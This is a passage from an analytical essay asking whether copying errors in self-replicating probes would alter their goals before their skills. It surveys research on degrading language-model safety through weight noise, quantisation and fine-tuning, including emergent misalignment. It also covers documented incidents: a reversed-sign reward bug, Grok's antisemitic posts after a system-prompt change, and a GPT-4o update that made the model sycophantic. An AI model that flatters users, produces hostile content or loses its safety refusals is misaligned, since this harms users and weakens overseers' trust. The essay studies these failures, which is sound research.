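Batali and Grundy gave their agents a harder task. Each world had 16 states and four actions, and the agents were not told directly which states were good for them. In the easiest world, a state was a four-digit binary number and each action flipped one digit. An agent gained a point of fitness when two digits were 1s, lost a point when three or four were, and otherwise got nothing. An innate network had to evaluate the results of the agent's actions and guide the agent's learning.

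In some cases the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to improve what the agents learned. But the evaluations tended to misrepresent the worlds systematically, and these distortions often made the agents' behaviour more successful. Selection therefore preserved evaluations that helped the agents reproduce, even where they were inaccurate. A probe's designers would want the undistorted goal preserved, even if a distorted one happened to produce more probes.

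Selection can also fail to supply a goal that a population needs. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that had to eat and mate, but rewarded their learning only with energy. The agents lost interest in mating, which uses time and energy, until the experimenters added a separate reward for it. An agent rewarded only with energy could forage very well and leave no descendants, like a probe that had lost its goal of replication.

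### Changing the reward and keeping the learner

Other experiments isolate the effect of the goal by keeping the learning algorithm fixed and changing only its reward function, the rule that scores what the agent does. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried every reward function in a limited set and judged each by how well the resulting agent did at the designer's task. In one of their worlds, an artificial animal's success depended only on staying fed, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best reward function also penalised thirst, although thirst didn't affect the final score directly.

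Many other rewards also did better than the obvious one, which rewarded the agent only for success at the task. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute this to the agent's limitations. An agent with little time or foresight may serve its designer better by pursuing a different goal from the designer's. A change to the reward text can therefore leave the agent doing the original job, sometimes better than before. For a probe, such a change would count as harmless or even helpful, although it affects the goal module.

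In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) evolved reward functions using genetic programming, which alters and recombines the code of small programs and keeps the versions that do best. They found reward functions that helped agents learn faster than the task's own reward did. They thought the method would be most useful for agents with short lives or changing surroundings.

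Language models have since been used for the editing. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. A standard algorithm trained a robot on each version, and GPT-4 then revised the best version using the results. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. The comparison with copying errors is loose, because GPT-4's edits were meant to improve the reward, while a cosmic ray is as likely to make it worse as better.

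None of these results gives f, because all of the searches score agents on the designer's task. An agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would score as low as one that learned nothing, and the search would discard both. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to alter the reward at random, train an agent on each version, and compare each agent with one that moves at random, scoring both under that altered reward. An agent that clearly beat random movement but ignored the original task would be the equivalent of a goal-only mutant.

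This test is complicated because some altered rewards are trivial, such as one for standing still, and an agent could score perfectly on them without any skill worth worrying about. The experimenter would also need to know whether the learner could still master the original task if the original reward were restored. In a separated design it always could, because the error is in the reward. It would be more informative to measure how much of the world an agent with an altered reward learns to control.

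### Random edits to ordinary software

A goal module could be made of program code, which Ellery assumed most mutations would break. Schulte and colleagues tested this assumption in *Software mutational robustness* (2014). They made random edits to 22 programs, such as deleting a line of code or copying it elsewhere, and ran each program's own tests on the result. More than 30 per cent of the edits left the test results unchanged. This held for several programming languages and for edits to both source code and the low-level instructions compiled from it.

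Some of those harmless edits might have failed a more thorough test. The figure also doesn't separate the remaining edits into those that broke the program and those that made it do something else well, which matters more for the question of goals. For example, an edit that reverses a comparison in a sorting program may make it sort perfectly from largest to smallest. The program would then fail nearly every test, just like one that crashed. A test suite checks whether software does what its makers intended, so it can't distinguish lost skill from a changed aim unless somebody writes tests for each.

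In *Measuring Failed Disruption Propagation in Genetic Programming* (2022), Langdon, Al-Subaihin and Clark investigated why so many errors have no effect. They studied programs structured as large trees, where each operation passes its result up to the next until the root gives the answer. Changing a part deep in the tree usually changed some intermediate values, but on average up to 83.3 per cent of these disruptions disappeared before they reached the root.

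Each operation on the way up can discard information, and an error can disappear as a result, which is called masking. For example, if the program takes the larger of 50 and 12, an error that turns 12 into 19 doesn't change the result. An error has more chances to be masked when more of these operations lie between it and the output.

Errors in a goal can be masked even when a planner consults the goal in every decision. Only a few operations separate the goal from the choice of a plan, which would seem to reduce masking, but the last one is a comparison, which hides every error too small to change the ranking. In the earlier table of priorities, 25 of the 32 possible bit flips in the weight on copying left the best plan unchanged for this reason.

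Repeated use then makes a hidden error more likely to affect a decision. If an error would change one decision in a hundred, the chance that it has changed none after 1,000 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. But it changes only close decisions, where the original goal ranked two plans almost equally, so each change does little harm by the designers' standards. An error large enough to reverse a clear preference would appear much sooner.

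How soon an error in the goal shows up therefore depends partly on how often a probe uses the goal. On Kowald's figures, a probe that chooses one overall plan at each star makes perhaps one major decision every 1,000 years. A small error could stay hidden for many generations of probes and first affect the mission at a star where surveying and copying were nearly equal in value. If the planner uses the goal at every small step, the designers could detect the same error earlier, provided they or their software compared each decision with the one the original goal would have led to.

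### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a computer simulation in which short programs copy their own instructions, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. They get extra time by performing logical operations on numbers. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami started populations from a program of 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself, and the other 35 were filler that did nothing when they ran. A random change to this program would hit the copying routine 30 per cent of the time. The other changes would hit filler, although replacing filler with an active instruction could still have an effect.

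Mutations could also change what the evolving programs calculated without stopping them from copying themselves. In one lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, a mutation removed a program's ability to perform a simple logical operation and cut its fitness by more than half. The program still reproduced, and the next mutation in the line produced the most complicated operation in the experiment, which depended on the earlier, apparently harmful change.

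*Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (Lenski, Ofria, Collier and Adami, 1999) found that the average mutation did less harm to complex programs than to simple ones. The simple programs had evolved to copy themselves without performing logical operations, so presumably a larger part of each had to work for it to reproduce. In a complex program, an error could disable one operation without affecting copying. By analogy, a probe whose instructions are mostly about its mission would survive more of its copying errors than a probe that only copies itself, but more of the survivors would have altered missions.

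The analogy doesn't extend to goals, because an Avida program doesn't represent any outcome as a goal. The environment determines which calculations earn processor time, so when a program performs a different calculation, its behaviour changes but no stored goal does. Ackley and Littman's creatures do have stored evaluations, but a mutation to these altered only what a creature would learn to do. A probe with a planner would act on an altered goal immediately, using all its inherited skills.

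## Experiments that damage the weights of language models

Unlike Ackley and Littman's creatures, whose goals were held in known bits, large language models keep their values and skills in one set of weights, and nobody can point to the part that holds the values. Today's models are therefore the best available test of the integrated design. Several groups have randomly damaged the weights of such models and checked what still worked. They measured skill with exam-style tests, and most measured values by refusal, a model's trained tendency to turn down requests for harmful help.

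Refusal is only a proxy for values. A damaged model that helps with a dangerous request may have lost its aversion to harm, but it may instead have failed to recognise the danger, or just begun its answer with the wrong word. It also hasn't acquired a goal of its own, since it is doing what the user asked. In a probe, losing refusal would be more like losing a restraint, such as a rule that protects inhabited planets, than gaining a new mission.

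### How much noise a model tolerates

The simplest way to damage a network is to add a small random number to every weight. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, drew these numbers from a normal distribution and gradually raised the noise level, meaning the distribution's standard deviation. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with eight billion weights. The scores did not fall steadily. They stayed flat over a range of noise levels and then collapsed, which is why the paper compares the pattern to a basin. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

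| Test | Undamaged score | Roughly flat up to a noise level of |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (AdvBench) | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.76 | 0.0015 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.0015 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.88 | 0.0015 |

The programming score then slid to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003 and 0.45 at 0.005, and reached zero at 0.006.

Safety was the first to drop from its plateau, but only by one test step of 0.0005. From the whole curves, Chen and colleagues judge the safety region to be as wide as the basic-skill region in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. Programming had a narrow region in Llama and Qwen. If a probe's values tolerated noise as well as Qwen's refusals do, its programming ability would probably fail before its values changed.

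However, the paper's noise levels are hard to reconcile. It also quotes coherent refusals from Qwen2.5-7B at a noise level of 0.01, well above the level at which the programming score reached zero. If both figures use the same scale, this model can still refuse politely at noise levels that leave it unable to program.

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences to the order of training. The first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, creates a wide region for basic skill, and later stages add narrower ones for safety, mathematics and programming. Models that also process images show a similar ranking. Reading text in a picture survived the most noise, while visual reasoning and safety both failed at lower levels. Abilities that are difficult or learned late therefore seem fragile, whether they are values or skills.

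Larger models also tolerate more noise. The flat region of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model, and the 0.5B model hardly has one. The strongest models of 2026 may tolerate even more, but the series ends at 32 billion weights, so it can't be safely extrapolated to them.

### Refusals and skill under the same damage

A flat region says little about what happens beyond its edge, where values might fail before skills. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured both as the damage increased. They used the average accuracy on eleven standard tasks for skill, and three different ways to count harmful compliance. The first was a classifier trained for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The second was Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier. The third simply counted every answer that didn't open with a standard refusal phrase. The results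 for Llama-3-8B were:

| Damage | Accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Weakest weight noise | 0.649 | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.163 |
| Strongest weight noise | 0.599 | 0.167 | 0.223 | 0.283 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.653 | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.228 |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 0.560 | 0.257 | 0.370 | 0.413 |

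Under weight noise, refusals and accuracy declined at broadly similar rates, and which declined faster depends on the measure. At the strongest noise level, accuracy fell by 12 per cent. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model did not comply with fell from 89 to 83 per cent, a loss of 7 per cent, and the same calculation gives losses of 15 and 17 per cent on the other two measures. Compliance on HarmBench rose by more than half, but this increase is relative to a low starting rate.

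The damage to skill was also worse than it appears from the accuracy. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 8.3 to 20.8, roughly the difference between choosing among eight equally likely words and choosing among 21. A probe has to get many things right in a row. If damage cut its chance of success by 12 per cent at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only 28 per cent as often as before and would hardly count as a viable mutant.

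Rounding comes closer to a goal-only change. It replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values (sixteen, if each weight has four bits) to save memory. In Llama-3-8B, rounding reduced accuracy by less than 4 per cent, while the share of harmful requests that the model didn't comply with fell by about 11 per cent on all three measures. Rounding isn't a random error, but a probe that had built too little memory might round its weights to make them fit, and all its descendants would inherit the rounded weights.

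The effect did not appear in Qwen2-7B, where the same rounding lowered accuracy from 0.684 to 0.662 and slightly reduced harmful compliance on HarmBench, from 0.297 to 0.277. Qwen2-7B had less refusal to lose because it already complied with nearly a third of the requests before the rounding.

### When a broken model counts as a harmful one

Rounding Qwen2-7B's activations to four bits, as well as its weights, raised its perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,200, which left the model almost unable to produce language. (Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text.) Its harmful compliance was 100 per cent by the refusal-phrase measure, 72 per cent by Llama Guard 3 and zero by the HarmBench classifier.

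Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so the third measure counts all of it as compliance. The HarmBench classifier apparently counts a response as compliance only if it would help with the request. The measures also disagree when the damage is less extreme. Under the strongest weight noise, Qwen2-7B's compliance rose from 0.307 to 0.390 according to Llama Guard 3 but fell from 0.297 to 0.249 according to the HarmBench classifier.

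A goal-only mutant must pursue the wrong goal competently, so the HarmBench classifier is the most relevant of the three measures. It also shows the smallest effect of heavy noise. Some of the apparent loss of safety in these experiments is probably a loss of coherence. The same may be true of the collapse beyond the edge of the basin, where Chen and colleagues found that every score fell, including safety.

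### Noise in the activations

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations rather than the weights. This noise disappears when the computation ends, so it would not carry over to a copy. The experiment can still show whether the computations behind refusal are more easily disrupted by noise than those behind reasoning.

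In most of the models the researchers tested, noise increased harmful outputs, by up to 27 per cent, while the text remained readable. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. This seems like good evidence that values fail before capabilities do, but it has two weaknesses.

They tested refusals and reasoning on different models. The reasoning model was a version of Llama retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests before they added any noise, so it had few refusals left to compare with its reasoning. With noise, its solutions kept their general structure, but its answers got worse. It solved four of fifteen mathematics competition problems without noise, about four at moderate noise levels, and about one at the two highest levels.

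Shahani and Scheutz also chose the noise levels for each model by looking for a range in which the score clearly changed and the text still made sense. This was a reasonable way to find out whether such a range exists, but it gives little evidence of how often random damage would fall within it. They found no such range in Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no text at all as the noise increased. A probe whose values responded to damage as Qwen2.5 did would break down before it became a competent mutant. They suggest that Qwen2.5's additional reinforcement learning explains the difference, but they compared existing models and did not vary the training themselves.

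Their other experiments support the idea that late training is fragile whatever it teaches. They trained several copies of Gemma 2B on school mathematics, some for longer or on more examples. The additional training helped at first, but under strong noise all the copies ended up with similar scores, so the skill faded in the same way as refusals do. A 7B model from Mistral complied with 70 per cent of harmful requests even without noise, which suggests this company's models had little safety training at the time. That could be why Chen and colleagues found such a narrow safety region in a different Mistral model.

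A probe's values might therefore be fragile if its designers added them at the end of training, as the makers of current models do. The integrated design doesn't require designers to add the values last.

### From noise to flipped bits

Copying errors flip bits, and a flipped bit changes one weight, while noise changes every weight slightly. One way to compare them is by the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Chen and colleagues report that noise at a level of 0.003 has a total length of about 251 for Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.001, where the safety score begins to change, the length is a third of that, about 84.

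Suppose for simplicity that every weight is 0.01, as in the earlier example. An error in the highest exponent bit then changes a weight to 655, and this one error is longer than all the noise at a level of 0.003. Flipping any of the other fifteen bits changes the weight by at most 0.15. It would take about 4.4 million errors in those bits, scattered through the network, to reach a length of 84.

If scattered errors act like noise of the same length, the earlier illustration, in which 10,000 small errors shifted a network's goals, set that number too low by a factor of more than 400. A network of this size has about 112 billion bits, so at an error rate of 10⁻¹² it picks up roughly one error every nine copies, and 4.4 million small errors would take about 42 million generations to accumulate. At Kowald's pace of 1,000 years per generation, that is three times the age of the universe. Slow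 drift in values through small errors is therefore a negligible danger for a network like this one, even at the higher of the two error rates considered earlier.

Large errors occur much sooner, because one flip in sixteen hits the highest exponent bit. In the *Rotated Robustness* trials, a few random corruptions ruined the model and most hardly affected it. Some large errors could change a model's conduct without ruining it. Noise experiments change every weight slightly, so they can't detect the effects of a large change to a single weight. The most useful missing experiment would flip high exponent bits one at a time and test each damaged copy for both refusals and skill. This would directly estimate h, the share of single-bit errors that change only the goals.

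### Competent variants close to the original

Tests of average damage can also miss changes that make a model different without making it worse. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for such changes in the neighbourhood of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They defined the density of solutions as the probability that a random change ε improves a model's score s on some task by at least a margin m:

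δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ is the original weights and ε is noise at a level of 0.005. The density of improved variants rose steadily with model size. They were extremely rare near a small model, but random guessing found them easily near a large one.

Most of these variants were specialists, and a copy that gained on one task tended to lose on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, then subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from one. The result is 0 if the copies rank the same on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, so noisy copies of larger models differed more in which tasks they did well.

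A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety comes from the training data. They trained a simple network to continue curves, such as waves, straight lines and sawtooth patterns, then gave it the start of a straight line. Noisy copies of the network continued the line in many different ways, each resembling something from the training data. When the network had learned only straight lines, nearly all the noisy copies continued the line correctly. By analogy, a model trained on the writing of people with many different aims might have neighbours with different aims, but a model trained for one purpose might not. Gan and Isola mention the possibility of "thickets of personalities", but they measured skills and did not test for changes in values.

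Their results are also hard to reconcile with the basin. At a noise level of 0.005, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its programming score. At the same stated level and in the same family of models, Gan and Isola found many variants that worked as well as the original or better.

Part of the improvement was only in the format of the answers. Voting among the fifty best variants of a 3B model was 86.7 per cent accurate on school mathematics. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems that it had got wrong.

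Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, asked whether the weights had to change at all. They first reproduced the earlier gains. On an arithmetic puzzle, voting among noisy copies raised the accuracy of the model OLMo-3-7B from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent. Adding noise to only one of the network's blocks achieved much of the same gain. They then left all the weights unchanged and added a fixed random preference for some words over others to each copy's output scores. On a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while adding noise to all the weights raised it to 74.7 per cent.

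Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains from noisy copies to varied output, selecting good copies using practice questions, and voting. In one chemistry test, noisy copies of a small model seemed to have become much better at classifying reactions, but as a group they gave the most common answer to 76 per cent of the questions and scored lower than a rule that always gave that answer. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that real specialists exist near the original weights, and the language models they tested had at most seven billion weights.

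If they are right, many apparent specialists have the same knowledge as the original and a different habit of speech. This weakens the case that competent mutants with new goals are common. It also shows that a small change can alter behaviour. If a probe's outputs were commands instead of words, it would carry a fixed preference for "mine" over "survey" to every star, and every copy would inherit that preference. This would be more a habit than a goal, because the probe wouldn't make plans to satisfy it, but it might be just as destructive to asteroids.

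### Whether safety has a place of its own

How often a random error changes a network's values depends partly on how many of its weights encode those values. If only a small, separate group of weights encoded them, training would have produced something like a goal module inside an integrated design.

The evidence conflicts. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports a safety circuit, a small set of network components on which safe behaviour depends. Several groups have found that removing a small, well-chosen part of a model stops most of its refusals and leaves its general ability largely intact. But Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a linear subspace specific to safety, meaning a set of directions in which changing the weights would alter safety and nothing else, and found none.

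These findings may be compatible, because one side looked for parts of the network and the other for directions in which its weights can change. Refusal could depend on a few components even if most changes to a network's safety also change something else.

Results on individual layers suggest that the location of safety depends on the method used to find it. Liu and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B in three ways. One standard measure of importance selected layers 13 to 16, in the middle of the network, and another selected layers 28 to 31, at the end. For the third ranking, which is the most relevant to random errors, they damaged one layer at a time, by noise and by rounding, and recorded how much the model's safety declined. This selected a more scattered set, layers 12, 24, 29 and 31.

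Even a compact circuit would be much larger than an explicit goal. A circuit that took up 1 per cent of the network in the earlier worked example would have 10¹⁰ bits, a million times as many as the probe's goal module. In that module, corrupting any one of 1,000 bits would produce a new working goal. The integrated network would have just as many such bits if only one in ten million bits of the circuit had that effect.

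The removal results show that values and skills can be separated in a trained network, but not how often random errors would separate them. Removing a circuit means disabling all of it and nothing else. Random errors would be spread across the network, so if the circuit makes up 1 per cent of it, a thousand errors inside the circuit would come with about 99,000 elsewhere. A single error could fall inside the circuit without any others, but most computations in a network presumably survive the loss of one weight.

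### Small changes with large effects on conduct

The best evidence that a slight change can affect values more than skill comes from training. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples in which an assistant secretly put security flaws into code it wrote for users. The model then gave hostile answers and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. A second model, trained on the same requests but with safe code, remained well behaved. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is better evidence about values than refusal is, because the model volunteered its hostility and was not just obeying a malicious user. Small trained adapters, which are sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, can also cause broad misalignment.

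Chen and colleagues worked out the direction in which training on each of the two sets of code would push the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, then moved the weights in each direction. The model's general knowledge survived equally far in both, but its refusals disappeared much sooner in the direction of the flawed code. This model's safety can therefore fail in at least one direction while its knowledge remains, which is what a goal-only mutation in an integrated network would look like.

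Training can damage a model's refusals while moving its weights only a short distance. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a common set of harmless instructions, its weights moved by 3.14 or 0.25, depending on the size of the training steps. A few steps of training on harmful examples moved them by only 0.071. Random noise of length 251 can leave most refusals in place. In an older experiment by Qi and colleagues (2023), harmless training alone raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An integrated probe that keeps learning as it travels could therefore face a greater risk to its values from its own training than from copying errors.

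The number of weights that must change can also be tiny. Gan and Isola mention work from 2026 in which a model learned to solve mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 parameters. The model learned a skill rather than a goal, however, and an algorithm chose the values instead of random errors. If each value had to fall within the right tenth of its range, random values would succeed once in 10¹³ attempts, which is a hundred times the number of copies in a galaxy-wide fleet. Nearly all copies in the fleet would also have no error in any of the 13 parameters.

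### Why chance rarely finds such a change

The same problem arises when a change involves all the weights at once. A network with 10¹⁰ weights can change in 10¹⁰ independent directions. If a random change is scaled so that the squares of its components along these directions add up to 1, the average square is 10⁻¹⁰ and a typical component is the square root of that, 10⁻⁵. Any direction can serve as one of the axes, including the one that makes the model hostile. A random change therefore typically overlaps with that direction by about one hundred-thousandth, and half the time it points the opposite way.

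Adding noise at level σ to every weight shifts a network by about σ along any given direction, however many weights it has. The total length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise at level 0.003 has a length of 251 but typically moves the model by only 0.003 in the direction that a particular course of training would take.

Suppose that shifting the weights by 0.071 in the right direction, as far as the short course of harmful training moved them, were enough to change the model's behavior. Noise at a level of 0.003 would have to produce a shift 24 times its typical size in that direction, and the chance of that is less than one in 10¹²⁰. Such shifts would become common only at a noise level of about 0.07, more than ten times the level at which the model could no longer program, so random noise would destroy the model long before it was likely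 to produce the harmful shift.

The argument is weaker if many directions have the same effect. If a shift of 0.071 in any combination of k independent directions changes the model's values, then noise at level σ produces a shift of about σ√k within that set. At σ = 0.003, the shift reaches 0.071 once k is about 560, which is tiny compared with seven billion. Gan and Isola cite evidence that useful directions are plentiful, since training often succeeds even when confined to a small, randomly chosen set of directions.

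The number of such directions probably depends on the kind of change. Many different disturbances could weaken a restraint, but a particular new aim requires the weights to change in a coordinated way, so fewer directions should lead to it. Random errors in an integrated design would then be more likely to produce a probe that disregards whether a planet is inhabited than one that sets out to destroy inhabited planets.

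Direct sampling suggests that harmful directions are uncommon, but can't show that they are rare enough to make an integrated design less exposed to goal-only errors than one with a separate goal module. Chen and colleagues took 100,000 samples and concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged within the range they tested. Even if none of the samples had changed the score, the true share of directions that do could still have been as high as a few in 100,000. In the worked example, the integrated design was the more exposed if more than one error in a billion changed the goals alone.

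Flipping a single bit changes one weight, and the average squared overlap of that change with any given direction is again one divided by the number of weights. If the direction involves all the weights equally, every flip moves the model slightly along it. If it involves only 13 of seven billion weights, a random flip has about one chance in 500 million of hitting one of them, but a hit moves the model much further. A flip of the highest exponent bit that changes a weight by 655 would move Qwen2.5-7B by about 0.008 along an evenly spread direction, a ninth of the assumed 0.071. Almost all the rest of the change would be unrelated damage, leaving one weight tens of thousands of times too large.

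## Recorded accidents with reward functions and written instructions

A language model's values and skills share one set of weights, but its developers still write down some of what they want from it. They use a reward function during training and, once the model is in use, a system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before each conversation. Developers have several times changed one of these by mistake and then publicly described what the model did next.

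### A reversed sign in 2019

The best-known case comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People looked at four continuations at a time and chose the happiest, and a second network learned to predict their choices. Its prediction served as the reward, but the total that training maximised also included a penalty:

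total = s − βK

Here s is the predicted score, K measures how far the model's writing has moved from how it wrote before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model tends to produce strange strings of words that happen to score well. One sample from a model trained that way continues a passage about love with "easily easily easily!" and other gibberish.

Then a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their explanation is brief. It makes sense if the whole total changed sign and the penalty inside it changed sign a second time, as in the last row of this table:

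| Sign reversed | What training would maximise | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| None | s − βK | Fluent, cheerful text |
| Penalty only | s + βK | Gibberish |
| Whole total | −s + βK | Gibberish |
| Score only | −s − βK | Fluent text that people would rate very low |
| Whole total and penalty | −s − βK | The same |

On this reading, the accident combined two errors that would each have ruined the model alone.

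The penalty also explains why the text stayed fluent. If ρ is the probability that the original model would write a given continuation, Ziegler and colleagues show that ideal training makes its new probability proportional to ρ·e^(s/β). Reversing the sign of the score s changes this to ρ·e^(−s/β). Relative to a continuation that scores zero, one with s/β = −5 then becomes about 150 times more likely instead of 150 times less likely. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because its ρ is so small.

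The instructions had told the raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Because the reward's sign was reversed, their negative ratings trained the model to produce such text, and it soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that raters should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

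This very small change to an explicit specification left the model's command of English intact. The model had learned English before the faulty training began, so it was closer to a probe with a complete capability module than to one that learns everything from a corrupted rule. However, the continuations tested little skill because each was only about twenty words long, and a model could write them even if it had lost the ability to carry out a long plan.

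### Changed instructions for Grok

A change to a system prompt affects a model's next reply, whereas an error in a reward function shows up in the model's behaviour only after training has run for a while. In 2025, unapproved or mistaken prompt changes affected Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, at least three times. In February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an unapproved change made Grok briefly censor sources that said Musk and President Donald Trump were spreading misinformation.

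At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as admitting that the change had bypassed its code review. According to xAI, the new instruction directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget reports that, as a result, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a wrestling match or how often the broadcaster HBO had renamed its streaming service. The edit was presumably deliberate, so the incident was an accident only from xAI's point of view.

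Users noticed the odd replies at once, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says they lasted for a few hours. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that xAI did not disclose how it had altered Grok, so the size of the change is unknown. Grok's own answers did not settle the question, because it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea of white genocide but claimed on another occasion that its prompt told it to accept the idea as real. An engineer likewise could not rely on a probe's own answers to find out whether its goals had changed.

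Grok still wrote fluently that day, but it was worse at its job. When someone asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, it explained South African politics instead, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. A mutant probe that behaved this indiscriminately would be easy to spot.

#### Old instructions that came back

xAI published much more about the July accident, and *Groks instructies* reproduces its statement in full. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok caused a block of outdated instructions to be added to its prompt. The block had eleven lines and about 190 words, close to the 200 words assumed for the goal module in the earlier worked example.

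Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts. xAI's staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 that afternoon. They then tested the added lines and blamed three for the offensive replies. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that together they made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever views the thread already contained.

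The weights had not changed, and xAI said its other services built on Grok models were unaffected. A few dozen words were apparently enough to change the chatbot's behaviour, and xAI deleted them as part of the repair. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Those references came from the posts Grok was answering and from what the model had already learned, so nobody could have predicted the new behaviour from the altered text alone.

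There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company had deliberately told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which may have contributed to the posts. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows such incidents, could not find the line about political correctness in xAI's published prompt history. So outsiders can't check which instructions Grok was following, or for how long.

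If xAI's account is right, though, the text that redirected Grok was already in its software and only had to be switched back on. Random bit errors would practically never write eleven grammatical lines of instructions, but a single error could change a stored setting that determines which block of text a program loads. A probe that still stored an earlier mission's goals would run this risk, because one wrong bit in an address could replace its current goal with a complete, working old one. Designers could avoid that by erasing old goals before launch.

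### Rewards that changed the next model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT more flattering. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their relative weights shape the finished model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

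Adding user approval to the reward can make training favour flattery even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 8. The honest reply scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if approval is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply totals 7.2 and the flattering one 7.4, so training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

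OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

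This is better evidence than the Grok incidents that skills can survive a change of specification, because OpenAI had tested the model before releasing it. Its tests of mathematics, programming and general usefulness "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. However, engineers had chosen each change to the specification deliberately and misjudged the combined effect, so this was not a copying error.

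#### Goblins

In a harmless case from 2025 and 2026, a reward error spread much further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, but in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, it also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned one of these creatures than to other answers to the same problem.

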